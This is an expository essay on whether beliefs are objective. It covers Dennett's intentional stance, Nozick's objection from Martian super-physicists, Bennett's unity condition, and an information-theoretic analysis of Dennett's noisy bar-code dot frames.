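# Real Patterns: Are Beliefs and Other Higher-Level Descriptions Objective?

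## What is at stake in asking whether beliefs are real?

People predict and explain one another's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at a party this evening. Anyone who knows this expects Jay to stay away, and is usually right. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, hoping or wanting, directed at something that could be true or false (here, that Sally will be at the party). Philosophers call the everyday use of such states to predict and explain behavior folk psychology. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, treat it as a common-sense theory whose principles one can write down. One central principle is roughly that if someone wants something, has no overriding desire, and believes that a certain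 action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will take that action.

Nobody needs to know anything about Jay's brain to make the prediction. Yet Jay is a physical object, and a complete physical description of him would list particles and forces but no beliefs. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in *Real Patterns* (1991) that nothing is predictable where everything is random. Some order in the world must therefore explain why the prediction succeeds, and the dispute is over where that order lies.

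Dennett (1981) began *True Believers* with two opposing views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus. There is a fact inside the person, observers guess at it from outside, and a good enough brain science could correct their guesses. On the second, having a belief is more like having style or talent, and the verdict depends partly on what the person judging cares about. Most philosophers took these to be the only options, but Dennett drew on both. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction.

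### Three ways to predict a thing

That strategy is one of three that Dennett (1971) called stances in *Intentional Systems*. From the physical stance, one predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook uses this stance to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner, and a being that computed the whole future of the universe from its present state would be using it too.

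From the design stance, one ignores most of a system's physical detail and assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, or what natural selection shaped it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. This prediction assumes that the clock is in working order. Dennett remarks that if the clock were pumped full of liquid helium, one would have to go back to physics to predict its behavior.

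The intentional stance goes further and treats the system as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs. One follows rough rules, starting with the assumption that the system believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The list of desires starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. One assumes perfect rationality at first, then revises downward as the evidence demands. A false belief needs a special history, usually one that starts from true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one.

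Dennett's main example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer, whose behaviour can be predicted from all three stances. A repairman takes the physical stance when he predicts that an unplugged machine will do nothing. In principle, the same stance could predict the computer's moves by tracing energy through the circuits from the typed input to the printed reply, but the work would be hopelessly long. Someone who has the program can take the design stance and follow its instructions step by step, though by 1971 even the designers of the best machines could no longer do this. A human opponent does better to take the intentional stance, working out the best move given the rules and aims of chess and expecting the computer to make it. Of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen have any merit, so this stance narrows the options sharply even when it cannot pick out a single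 move.

Predictions that are easier to make can fail in more ways. A design-stance prediction fails if a part is broken. An intentional-stance prediction fails then too, and it also fails if the machine works as intended but its programmers designed it to play badly.

### Intentional systems

An intentional system is anything whose behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance. ("Intentional" is a technical word here. It refers to the way a belief or a desire is *about* something, and has no special connection with doing things on purpose.)

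Dennett's account of intentional systems changed between his 1971 and 1981 papers in a way that matters for objectivity. In 1971, whether something counted as an intentional system depended on the strategy a person used to predict and explain its behaviour, so a chess computer could be one for its opponent but not for its engineer. He also declined to claim that intentional systems really have beliefs; it was enough that one could predict them by ascribing beliefs. By 1981 he argued that being a true believer is nothing more than being an intentional system, and this later account is meant to stop that status from depending on the observer.

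The class is very wide. Without having studied mice, we predict that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will head for the cheese. The strategy also works, a little, on clams and thermostats. Dennett saw an enormous difference of degree among these cases, but no point at which real belief begins. A thermostat has perhaps half a dozen "beliefs", and they concern room temperature only because someone has connected the device to a boiler. If it were connected to a water tank instead, the same states would concern the water level. Almost no such substitution is possible with a human being, because a person's senses and actions tie their inner states to their surroundings in so many ways.

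### Two terms for how the levels relate

Most parties to the debate accept that what people believe depends somehow on physical facts. Philosophers usually call this dependence supervenience, which means that there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates it with a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because that arrangement can't change unless the molecules do. But it will not sell for the same price, because the price also depends on who painted it. Mental states may likewise depend on more than the brain. Bennett (2025) observes in *Supervenience* that a hallucination and an accurate perception could have exactly the same neural basis.

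The dependence usually runs one way. Physicalists, who hold that everything is ultimately physical, say that two physically identical people must be mentally identical. According to Bennett, many also accept that two people could feel the same pain while their brains differ in detail. This possibility is called multiple realisability, meaning that one higher-level state or kind can have many physically different bases, called its realisers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees.

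Together, the two ideas make the status of beliefs puzzling. If the physical facts fix what Jay believes, it is hard to see what his beliefs add to those facts. But if the same belief can be realised physically in many different ways, there may be no single physical kind to identify it with.

### Five positions

Dennett arranged the main answers by how much reality they grant to beliefs, and placed his own in the middle.

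Jerry Fodor, at one end of the debate, held that beliefs are items in the brain as literally as cells and viruses are items in the body. He took them to be sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code that the brain stores and uses in reasoning and action. He held that the pattern folk psychology picks out is real only if it matches a pattern of these structures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept a looser version, on which believing something involves having an inner representation of it. They disagree about the format of these representations, which some compare to sentences and others to maps or the activity of neural networks.

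Donald Davidson looked for the pattern in what people say and do. An interpreter who tries to make rational sense of a person will find it there. Two interpreters may describe the same beliefs in different terms, and Davidson thought this was as harmless as giving the same temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Dennett called his view mild realism. On this view, beliefs are as real as the patterns they describe and need not be separate items in the brain. He differed from Davidson mainly in allowing that two interpretations of a person might genuinely conflict with nothing to settle which was right.

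An imaginary alien in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates what divides both of them from Fodor. Rudolfo steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every respect like his neighbours, but nobody knows what is inside his head. Those who immediately say he believes that a field goal is worth three points are treating his actual and potential behaviour as what matters. A follower of Fodor would want to know what is inside his head before answering.

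Richard Rorty, as Dennett reads him, placed the pattern in the eye of the beholder. Users of folk psychology would then be certifying its success for one another, much as believers in astrology do. Dennett replied that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others. Folk psychology, by contrast, has a track record that its users can defend in "coldly objective terms".

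Paul Churchland, at the far end, defends eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist and that brain science will replace talk of them. He still praises folk psychology as a predictive tool, calling it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". But he bets that neuroscience will find a pattern so much clearer that people will give up folk psychology, except perhaps in daily life.

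Rorty aside, philosophers in this debate disagree less about whether the method works than about what its success shows. Philosophers also remain divided on related questions. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked what grounds intentionality, or what makes a mental state about something. Of the 717 respondents counted for this question in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 35% favoured an answer in terms of causes or biological functions, and about 15% favoured one in terms of interpretation, the approach Davidson and Dennett take.

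### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had long compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are useful fictions, since the attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not really involve two point masses. Fred Dretske argued that they are perfectly real, because the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon and the resultant force does act through a point.

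Dennett responded by asking instead which abstract objects are useful because they help to represent real forces and properties clearly, and he wanted to judge beliefs by that standard. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and so is what he called "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Both are exactly defined, and any answer to whether abstract objects exist must apply to both, so it can't explain why physics textbooks mention only the centre of gravity. Nobody has ever needed the lost sock centre, but an engineer needs a loaded lorry's centre of gravity to work out whether it will tip over.

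Smith identified a weakness in the comparison. Treating the Moon as a point mass approximates a fuller calculation available in physics, but Dennett did not think of beliefs as approximations to a more accurate account in other terms. He thought that anyone who did without them would miss a real pattern, and a description's usefulness in calculation is not enough to establish that.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

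Ascribing beliefs also needs a test of usefulness, because one can ascribe them to anything. Dennett raises this problem for his own view in *True Believers*. Suppose a lectern is a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all else to stay there. We would predict that it will not move, and it doesn't. If this correct prediction makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system and the term is worthless.

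His answer was that the stance must let us predict things we could not predict before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With the mouse, we work out the beliefs and desires from its situation and then learn something about where it will go.

This rules out the lectern, but it makes the test depend on what we could predict beforehand, and so on how clever we are. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs, and a physicist of unlimited powers might likewise gain nothing by crediting Jay with them. The lectern test would then make Jay a believer for his friends and a mere mechanism for the physicist, a result that Dennett himself suggested would be intolerable. He replied that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the facts about how well it would work are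 "perfectly objective". A critic can grant both points and still ask how the stance can reveal anything objective if it is a tool for limited minds. How well reading glasses work is also an objective fact, but the need for them is a fact about eyes and not about print.

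## Would a being that predicts every particle miss anything about us?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised the case of a physicist with unlimited powers as an objection some years before Dennett answered it in *True Believers*. Nozick imagined beings of vastly superior intelligence arriving from Mars, to whom we would be as simple as thermostats are to clever engineers. They can predict everything we do without using the intentional stance or even the design stance. Where we see brokers, buildings and sell orders on Wall Street, they see swarms of subatomic particles. From these they work out, days in advance, which ink marks will appear on the tape that carries the closing Dow Jones average. Dennett calls them Laplacean super-physicists, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who had the idea of using physics to calculate the entire future of the universe. Dennett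 leaves quantum randomness aside as a minor complication.

In steps, the objection is as follows:

1. To be a believer is to be an intentional system.
2. The stance counts for this purpose only if it gives an observer predictions that the observer could not otherwise make. (This condition disqualified the lectern.)
3. The Martians can predict everything we do from physics, so the stance gives them no new predictions.
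4. Therefore we are not believers from the Martians' point of view, although we are from our own.
5. Therefore whether someone is a believer depends on the intellectual limits of the observer, and is not an objective matter.

Dennett could not easily reject this argument's premises, because steps 1 and 2 are his own and step 3 only describes the Martians. Some of his earlier wording had also invited the objection. Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011), quotes passages in which Dennett called the beliefs we ascribe "idealized fictions" and "calculation bound entities". Stich described him as an instrumentalist, someone who treats beliefs as tools for prediction and takes no view on what goes on inside the believer. If beliefs are part of a method of calculation, beings with a better method can do without them.

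### Choosing a stance

Dennett holds that an observer is free to choose a stance, but that its success is a matter of objective fact. Suppose the Martians never think of a broker as wanting anything. They would still predict the broker well if they took the intentional stance. On this reading, being a believer depends on whether that strategy would succeed, even if the observer has a better one, so step 2 is false as it stands.

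However, Dennett needed step 2 to exclude the lectern, since Martians could also predict its behaviour correctly by crediting it with a wish to stay put. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, the lectern fails to qualify because we can predict it just as well, if not better, from the physical stance. But Martians can predict everything just as well from the physical stance, so this reason would exclude brokers too. Dennett therefore needed a difference between the behaviour of brokers and lecterns that doesn't depend on how else an observer could predict it.

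### Five hundred shares of General Motors

Dennett imagines Martians watching a stockbroker decide to buy 500 General Motors shares. From physics alone, they can predict how each finger will move when he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate when he speaks. But indefinitely many other finger motions and vibrations, even those of other people, could have replaced these without changing what the market did next. Dennett says that Martians who do not see this have failed to see a real pattern in the world they are observing.

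He compares the order to a spark plug. Many different devices can be screwed into the same socket without affecting how the engine runs, and someone who does not realise this has not understood what an internal combustion engine is. Similarly, society has "sockets" where any of the countless ways of ordering 500 shares has much the same effect. It also has pivot points, where what people do next depends on whether they believe or want a certain thing, not on any of the endless other ways they may be alike or different.

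Dennett had earlier applied the same thought to whole agents. In an example Stich retells, the internal processes of a robot, Ruth, model those of a woman, Mary, as closely as you like. A second robot, Sally, gives the same outputs as Ruth for the same inputs, but computes them differently. Ascribing Mary's beliefs and desires to either robot predicts its actions equally well. The three are interchangeable only if we describe their actions in everyday terms, since Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's.

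The lectern has no such range of substitutes. It does one thing, and attributing this to a wish does not connect it with anything else. So the broker example does show a difference in the behaviour itself.

The spark plug comparison supports less than Dennett wanted, though. Spark plugs have no beliefs, and a mechanic learns what they do from the design stance, by finding out what the engine requires of anything in that socket. The comparison gives a reason to think that someone who follows particles through a single course of events can miss a pattern, but not that only the intentional stance can supply it. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before the paper's publication, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that the intentional stance might be just one form of the design stance. He reasoned that an intentional system could not reach its goals with the information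 and computing power it has unless it were built that way. McCarthy also thought that Dennett's justification for talk of beliefs might be too pragmatic. He wanted more analysis of how physical things represent beliefs, and of why one can often ignore the details of the nervous system.

### The telephone call in Mrs Gardner's kitchen

Dennett continues the story with a contest in which a Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. They learn from her side of the conversation that the caller, whom she calls "dear", will be home within the hour with the boss for dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully.

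The Earthling predicts that within an hour a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop on the drive and two human beings will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of alcoholic liquid in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction but needs vastly more information. For example, she has to calculate that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid another vehicle, whose path she has plotted over hundreds of metres. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection. The Martian wonders how the Earthling knew that the person who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

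To the Martian this would look like magic. Dennett compares it with a fable by Somerset Maugham, in which a servant flees from Death in Baghdad to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him that night. Fatalists believe that certain things will happen whatever people do. Dennett calls them wrong but "almost right", because what people intend does tend to happen despite many kinds of physical disturbance, though not all.

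A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could include the Earthling in her physical calculations. She would then predict the Earthling's prediction and not be surprised by it. Dennett accepted this in a note to the paper, but held that she would still be baffled, because she would see a chunk of mechanism produce a true sentence about the car with almost none of the information she had needed.

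The Martian can predict everything the Earthling can, so any advantage the Earthling has in the contest must lie in explanation. But a thorough Martian need not stay baffled. She could trace how years of telephone calls and arriving cars had shaped the Earthling's brain, and so explain why it produces true sentences about events beyond its reach. She could also work out how the driver's brain and muscles would bring the car back on course after each disturbance. Her explanation would be enormously long, but Dennett stipulates that length is no obstacle to her.

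### Martians who make bets

Dennett himself points out a serious flaw in the contest. A Martian who competes against an Earthling already treats the Earthling as an intelligent being who believes the prediction and wants to win. If she sees this pattern in one Earthling, she should see it in the others too. Dennett suggests fixing the story by having the Earthling learn Martian and pass as a Martian. But he thinks the flaw is more instructive than the fix, because it shows that one cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards oneself and one's fellow intelligent beings.

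Dennett argues that one can take the physical stance towards an intelligent being, including oneself, only while also keeping up the intentional stance, at least towards oneself, and towards others if one wants to learn what they know. The Martians might fail to notice that humans are intentional systems, but they must have the concept, because beings who observe, theorise, predict and communicate regard themselves as intentional systems.

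Dennett considers beings with no use for communicating, predicting or observing, but says he cannot see what would lead us to call them intelligent. A critic might answer that Nozick needed only a predictor, which need not be intelligent. A machine that calculated each complete physical state of the world from the previous one would be enough, even if it had no thoughts about itself.

But that machine would not support step 4, which says that we are not believers "from the Martians' point of view", because something that only turns numbers into other numbers has no point of view. If the Martians do make judgements about us, they are believers themselves and have the concept of belief.

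This argument shows that any Martian who can join the dispute already has the idea of belief, but it does not show that the idea is true of anyone. People may be unable to stop thinking of themselves in a certain way and still be mistaken. Dennett has to rely on his examples of the broker and the telephone call to support his conclusion that the patterns must be there to describe wherever there are intelligent beings.

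### Three claims in one reply

Dennett's answer to Nozick runs together three claims that a critic may want to judge separately:

- The pattern in human behaviour is there whoever looks, and whether or not anyone looks.
- One can describe it from the intentional stance "and only from that stance".
- Anyone who misses it lacks an explanation, however good their predictions.

The Martians provide a way to test these claims. In Dennett's story, they work out what will happen. Physicists that good could also work out what would have happened if the broker had moved differently, by changing his movement in the starting conditions and running the same laws forward.

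Let *s* be the state of everything around the broker, *m* a movement of his fingers and vocal cords, and *R*(*s*, *m*) the resulting entry in the brokerage's books. Two movements *m* and *m*′ are interchangeable if *R*(*s*, *m*) = *R*(*s*, *m*′) for every *s* in a wide range of circumstances. The Martian repeats the calculation for every movement a human body can make. She finds the class of movements we call ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and she never considers what the broker believes or wants.

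This is good evidence that the pattern exists regardless of who is looking. The laws of physics and the surrounding circumstances fix which movements are interchangeable, so anyone who calculates correctly will get the same answer. This also reverses Nozick's worry. Step 5 made the status of believers depend on the observer's limitations, but the observer with the fewest limitations can best tell which movements make a difference.

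The calculation counts against the claim that one can describe the pattern *only* from the intentional stance, because the Martian seems to have found the pattern by working patiently through the physics.

### Did the Martian borrow her categories from us?

A defender of Dennett can reply that the predictor was told where to look. If she had recorded only the closing Dow Jones figure, placing an order for 500 shares might well have counted as interchangeable with scratching one's nose, because a single order that size might not change the figure. If she had recorded the position of every air molecule in the room, no two movements would have been interchangeable, because each disturbs the air in its own way. The class of orders for 500 shares appears only if she looks at something in between, such as the books, and it is people with beliefs and desires who care about the books.

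The reply has some force, but a being of unlimited powers can answer it by trying every way of grouping results. She can keep the groupings in which an event's group is enough to predict the groups of later events, without going back to the particles. She can do this without being told which groupings matter to humans.

Peter beim Graben's *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) describes how physicists move from the motions of individual particles to the temperature of a gas. They have to choose which properties to attend to, and in doing so they ignore some differences between microscopic states. Their choice yields a usable higher-level description only if the gas meets stability conditions, such as being in thermal equilibrium. Dennett had similarly said that an observer chooses which stance to take, but whether the stance works depends on the system being described.

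To get from orders to beliefs, the Martian would vary the broker's brain as well as his movements, and group his brain states by what he would go on to do in many different situations. A broker who thinks the price will rise buys only if he also wants the profit, so the Martian would need one set of groups for beliefs and another for desires, and would predict behaviour from the two together. For this reason, Dennett stressed in 1971 that one has to ascribe beliefs and desires together. If folk psychology works as well as he thinks, the Martian's finished theory would have much the same structure.

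Whether the Martian has described the pattern without the intentional stance depends on how the stance is defined. Dennett introduced it as a method that starts by working out what a rational agent ought to believe and want. The Martian never asked what the broker *ought* to think, so by that definition she did not use the stance, and Dennett is wrong that only the stance can capture the pattern. If the stance instead includes any description with the structure of beliefs and desires, she reached it by calculation. Dennett's claim would then be true, but only because anything that captured the pattern would count as the stance.

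### A test that does not mention the observer

A sympathetic critic offered Dennett a way to drop step 2 without readmitting the lectern. Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, asks why we should explain an animal's behaviour by its thoughts and wants when chemical explanations go wider and deeper. He considers four possible answers:

- Chemistry cannot explain some of the animal's movements.
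- Thoughts and wants bring out groupings that a chemical account would miss.
- We often do not know the chemistry.
- We may look at the animal however we like, and need no justification.

Bennett says nobody today believes that chemistry leaves such gaps. He thinks Dennett sometimes relies on our ignorance of the chemistry, and often sounds as if no justification were necessary. Neither would help against Nozick, because the Martians are not ignorant, and being free to look at us as they like gives them no reason to look at us as believers. That leaves the groupings, which Bennett thinks Dennett explained better than anyone but never made a firm requirement.

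Bennett's unity condition permits ascribing thoughts and wants only where doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is nothing for a belief to unify. Another animal might seek food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Its situations are alike in that it can do something in each that will bring it food, and its movements are alike in that they result in its getting food. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that merely resemble these. He does not find it credible that physiology would reveal any unity in these episodes that they do not also share with behaviour unconnected with food.

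The same condition governs which thoughts to ascribe. Suppose a monkey's call sends its companions up a tree. The monkey may have wanted them to believe that a leopard was near, or only to climb. Bennett would credit it with the first, more complicated wish only if there were evidence that it also calls when its companions could use the news of a leopard in other ways.

A Martian could apply this test as well as we can and would get the same results. People pass it, the lectern fails it, and the test never refers to what the observer already knew. Bennett concedes that the test makes the justification for ascribing thoughts a matter of degree, but he thinks thermostats are too low on the scale to count. Dennett, who saw no point at which real belief begins, would presumably resist that. Still, replacing step 2 with the unity condition blocks Nozick's argument and changes little else in Dennett's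 view.

The condition gives less support to the claim that the intentional stance is the only way to see the patterns. Bennett describes the hungry animal's situations and movements in terms of food and getting it. These are neither physical terms nor terms for beliefs or desires. In his account, we are entitled to ascribe thoughts because of facts that we can state without mentioning thoughts.

### Is there an explanation that the Martian lacks?

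*Dennett and the Intentional Stance* interprets Dennett's answer as mainly a claim about explanation, that the super-scientist could not explain some patterns without folk psychology. David Wallace (2024) uses physics to defend this idea in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*. He considers a sealed box, a few centimetres across, containing a fluid of about 10²⁴ atoms. A complete atomic description needs 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its velocity. Describing the contents completely as a fluid takes only a few smooth functions, which give the density, pressure and temperature at each place.

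Physicists have already done much of the Martian's work for fluids. They know how to derive the equations of fluid flow from the laws that govern the atoms, and for dilute gases and some other fluids, their detailed calculations match the data. Wallace nevertheless holds that, without fluid dynamics, various large-scale features would be "in principle inexplicable and in practice impossible to calculate".

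Only the words about principle can apply to a Martian, who can do any calculation in practice. Wallace accepts that the atomic laws produce the large-scale features, so those words most naturally mean that following one course of 6 × 10²⁴ numbers doesn't show why so many other arrangements of atoms would have flowed in the same way. But anyone who can derive the fluid equations from the atomic laws can find this out, and they would still be using fluid dynamics.

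The broker's case is similar. A Martian who follows only the actual course of events can say exactly how the order came about, but not which features of the call mattered. She can't say whether it would have gone differently if the broker had dialled with his left hand, or if he had expected the price to fall, so she lacks an explanation that any of his colleagues could give. A Martian who simulates the alternatives can answer every such question one at a time. If she also groups the answers, she has both the general explanation and the pattern.

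Dennett is therefore right to claim that anyone who misses the pattern lacks an explanation, though whether beliefs also cause what they explain is a separate dispute. But he has not shown that super-physicists would have to miss the pattern, and he does not quite claim this. He writes that they would be missing something *if* they did not also see us as intentional systems. That is enough to answer Nozick, whose argument works only if the Martians' way of seeing us leaves nothing out, but it does not show that an unlimited reasoner would need the intentional stance.

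### Physicists in the Martians' position

Beim Graben offers a laboratory case in which humans are the cleverer observers. The physicists Alexey Snezhko and Igor Aranson, with colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains formed snake-like structures that pumped water out at both ends. A snake began to swim when one end pumped harder than the other, or when a plastic bead blocked one end. It roamed the surface, growing and speeding up as it picked up loose spheres, and Aranson joked that it had a very bad temper.

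Beim Graben says that physicists fully understand these swimmers through mechanics, electrodynamics and fluid dynamics, but that an observer can hardly help treating them as hungry predators. He concludes that a cleverer observer can still use the intentional stance.

That is true, but Nozick never denied it. His Martians *could* treat us as agents, and the question was whether they would lose anything by not doing so. It is hard to see what the physicists would lose by not treating the swimmers as agents. If the same flows and magnetic forces explain every capture, Bennett's unity condition rules out attributing hunger to the swimmers, just as it does for the tentacled sea creature. The swimmers show how readily people see an agent in moving matter, so the temptation to take the intentional stance toward something is weak evidence that it has beliefs.

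Unlike Dennett, beim Graben does not count every intentional system as a true believer. He reserves the term for systems that remain intentional systems when the conditions of observation change. This gives the result Dennett wanted, but by making independence from the observer part of the definition.

### Indispensable for whom?

Dennett reprinted *True Believers*, which includes the Martian example, in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987). In the book's last chapter, he sketched a consensus that he saw emerging among philosophers who, like him, tie belief to interpretation. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore quote his sketch, according to which there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, but talk of them is "practically indispensable".

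Showing that we need higher-level descriptions in practice doesn't answer Nozick, because he stipulates that his Martians don't need them. *True Believers* gives a vivid example of our need. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could at once predict dozens of consequences. The President would confer with the Cabinet, the Secretary would be relieved of his duties, newspapers would comment, and readers would write letters about the comments. Dennett says that no imaginable *practical* extension of physics or biology could predict that chain of events. This is surely right about us, but it leaves open whether the same is true of a being without our limits.

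Critics thought Dennett's position was unstable because it mixed practical and objective claims. In *Instrumental Intentionality*, an article drawn from her 1988 book *Saving Belief*, Lynne Rudder Baker argued that his official theory conflicts with how he treats its key concepts, and that no one could resolve the conflict. She concluded that he had found no real alternative to the choice between accepting beliefs as scientifically respectable and holding that every statement ascribing them is false. Baker added that he was still developing his position and might no longer hold everything she attributed to him. The charge fits the phrase "calculation bound entities" better than it fits his reply to Nozick, in which the pattern exists whether or not anyone calculates with it.

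Jonathan Bennett advised Dennett to drop the word "stance" because it makes him sound less of a realist than he is. Bennett also noticed how often the commentators on *The Intentional Stance* in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1988, including Dretske and Stich, asked whether "beliefs and desires" are real. He thought this confused two questions: whether statements such as "the broker wants 500 shares" are objectively true, and whether the world contains items that the nouns "belief" and "desire" name. A Martian could list every particle in the broker's body, find no such items, and still have no reason to call the statement false.

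## What makes a pattern in data real rather than imagined?

Dennett's reply to Nozick depends on patterns that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. But people also see faces in clouds and lucky streaks at roulette, so Dennett needs a way to tell real patterns from ones the observer has made up. He proposed one in *Real Patterns*, ten years after *True Believers*, and tried it out on printed dots before applying it to beliefs. He aimed only to show that his middle position on beliefs was "quite possibly right", because a parallel position was demonstrably right about simpler things.

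### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six small pictures, which he called frames and labelled A to F. Each has 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. The program that produced them fills every row with alternating runs of ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black. Without interference, the result is five evenly spaced black squares, a pattern Dennett named "bar code".

The program also spoiled some dots at random, and Dennett varied only the proportion affected from frame to frame. The noise levels were 25 per cent in frame A, 10 in B, 25 in C, 1 in D, 33 in E and 50 in F (reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys, *Emergence*, 2008). The bars are almost perfect in D. In F nobody can see anything but random speckle, and Dennett tells readers they will have to take his word that the same program made it.

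The noise level is easiest to understand as the chance that the program flips a dot to the opposite colour. When that chance is one half, a dot inside a bar is as likely to be white as black, so no trace of the bars remains. If the program instead replaced dots with ones of random colour, half the replacements would match the original by chance, and the bars would still show in F.

Dennett thought we should resist saying that F still contains a bar code, even if knowing how he made the frames tempts us to, because "indiscernible pattern" sounds like a contradiction and he took that seriously. Whether F contains a pattern depends on the dots themselves, so he needed a way to measure what is in them.

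### Randomness as incompressibility

The crudest way to convey one of the frames to somebody who has never seen it is to send the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn. This takes one bit per dot, so 900 bits, and works equally well for any frame, however disorderly.

Dennett based his test for a pattern on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Chaitin defined a series of dots or digits as random if and only if no description much shorter than the series reproduces it exactly. Dennett concluded that a series contains a pattern if and only if a shorter description can reproduce it exactly. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez compare a record of a million coin tosses with a million-digit string that repeats "01" throughout. Sending the coin tosses takes about a million bits, but the other string can be sent as an instruction to print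 "01" half a million times.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *S*, written *K*(*S*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *S* in a fixed programming language. It is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, who arrived at the idea in the 1960s independently of Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff. In these terms, a 900-dot frame contains a real pattern if its *K* is less than 900 bits.

Very few frames pass. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ programs shorter than 890 bits, and each program prints at most one frame. So fewer than one frame in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. Anyone who fixes the language first and then finds a description that saves twenty bits can be fairly sure it is not a fluke.

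### How many bits the bars save

Dennett suggested describing frame D as the clean bar code plus a list of exceptions (dots 57, 88 and so on). Picking out one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. At 1 per cent noise there are about nine exceptions, and the list takes 88 bits. At 10 per cent there are about 90, and the list takes 883 bits, almost as many as the bit map. With more noise than that, this scheme takes more bits than the bit map.

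The list is wasteful because it puts the exceptions in an order. Ninety exceptions can be listed in 90! different orders, all of which describe the same frame, and choosing one of them uses up about 460 bits for nothing. An ideal code avoids this by spending few bits on what is common and more on what is rare. If each dot has a chance *p* of being flipped, a flipped dot costs log₂(1/*p*) bits and an unflipped one log₂(1/(1 − *p*)). The average cost for the whole frame is therefore

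900 × [*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))].

At 1 per cent noise, each of the nine flipped dots takes 6.6 bits to encode and each of the other 891 takes about a seventieth of a bit, for a total of 73 bits. The table gives the averages for all six frames, excluding the bits needed to describe the bar code itself.

| Frame | Noise | Flipped dots | Bits to list them by position | Bits in an ideal code | Saving of the ideal code over the bit map |
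|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,915 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 | 0 |

Dennett wrote that F's description would on average be "trivially longer" than the bit map. This is true if the sender states the bar code and then sends a second bit map to mark the flipped dots, but a list of the flipped dots' positions would be almost five times as long as the original bit map. The error doesn't affect his definition, which requires only that *some* description be shorter than the bit map.

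The length of the bar code's description matters more. Dennett's phrase, "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white, etc.", has 57 characters, which takes 456 bits at eight bits a character, a common way of storing text. With those bits included, the full description is still much shorter than the bitmap for D and 22 bits shorter for B, but it is longer for A, C and E. In a language designed for pictures, a command for drawing stripes might need only a few short numbers, perhaps 30 bits in total, and the descriptions of A, C and E would then also be shorter than the bitmap.

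Frame E is the marginal case. Its saving of 77 bits is only enough to encode fewer than ten characters of text, and chance variation in the printing changes that figure by about 14 bits either way. But the bars in E are not an accident. About 603 of its 900 dots match the clean bar code, whereas a random frame would match it in about 450, rarely more than 30 above or below. Someone who had the bar code in mind before looking would have no doubt it was there. The bits needed to state the pattern are best thought of as a correction for being free to choose any pattern after looking, and in a frame this small the correction can be larger than the saving.

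More data would settle the matter. Dennett describes a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data, and the bar code has to be stated only once, however large the window is. A frame seven times as tall as E, with the same noise, would save about 536 bits, enough to offset the bits needed even for the English phrase. A taller version of F would still save nothing.

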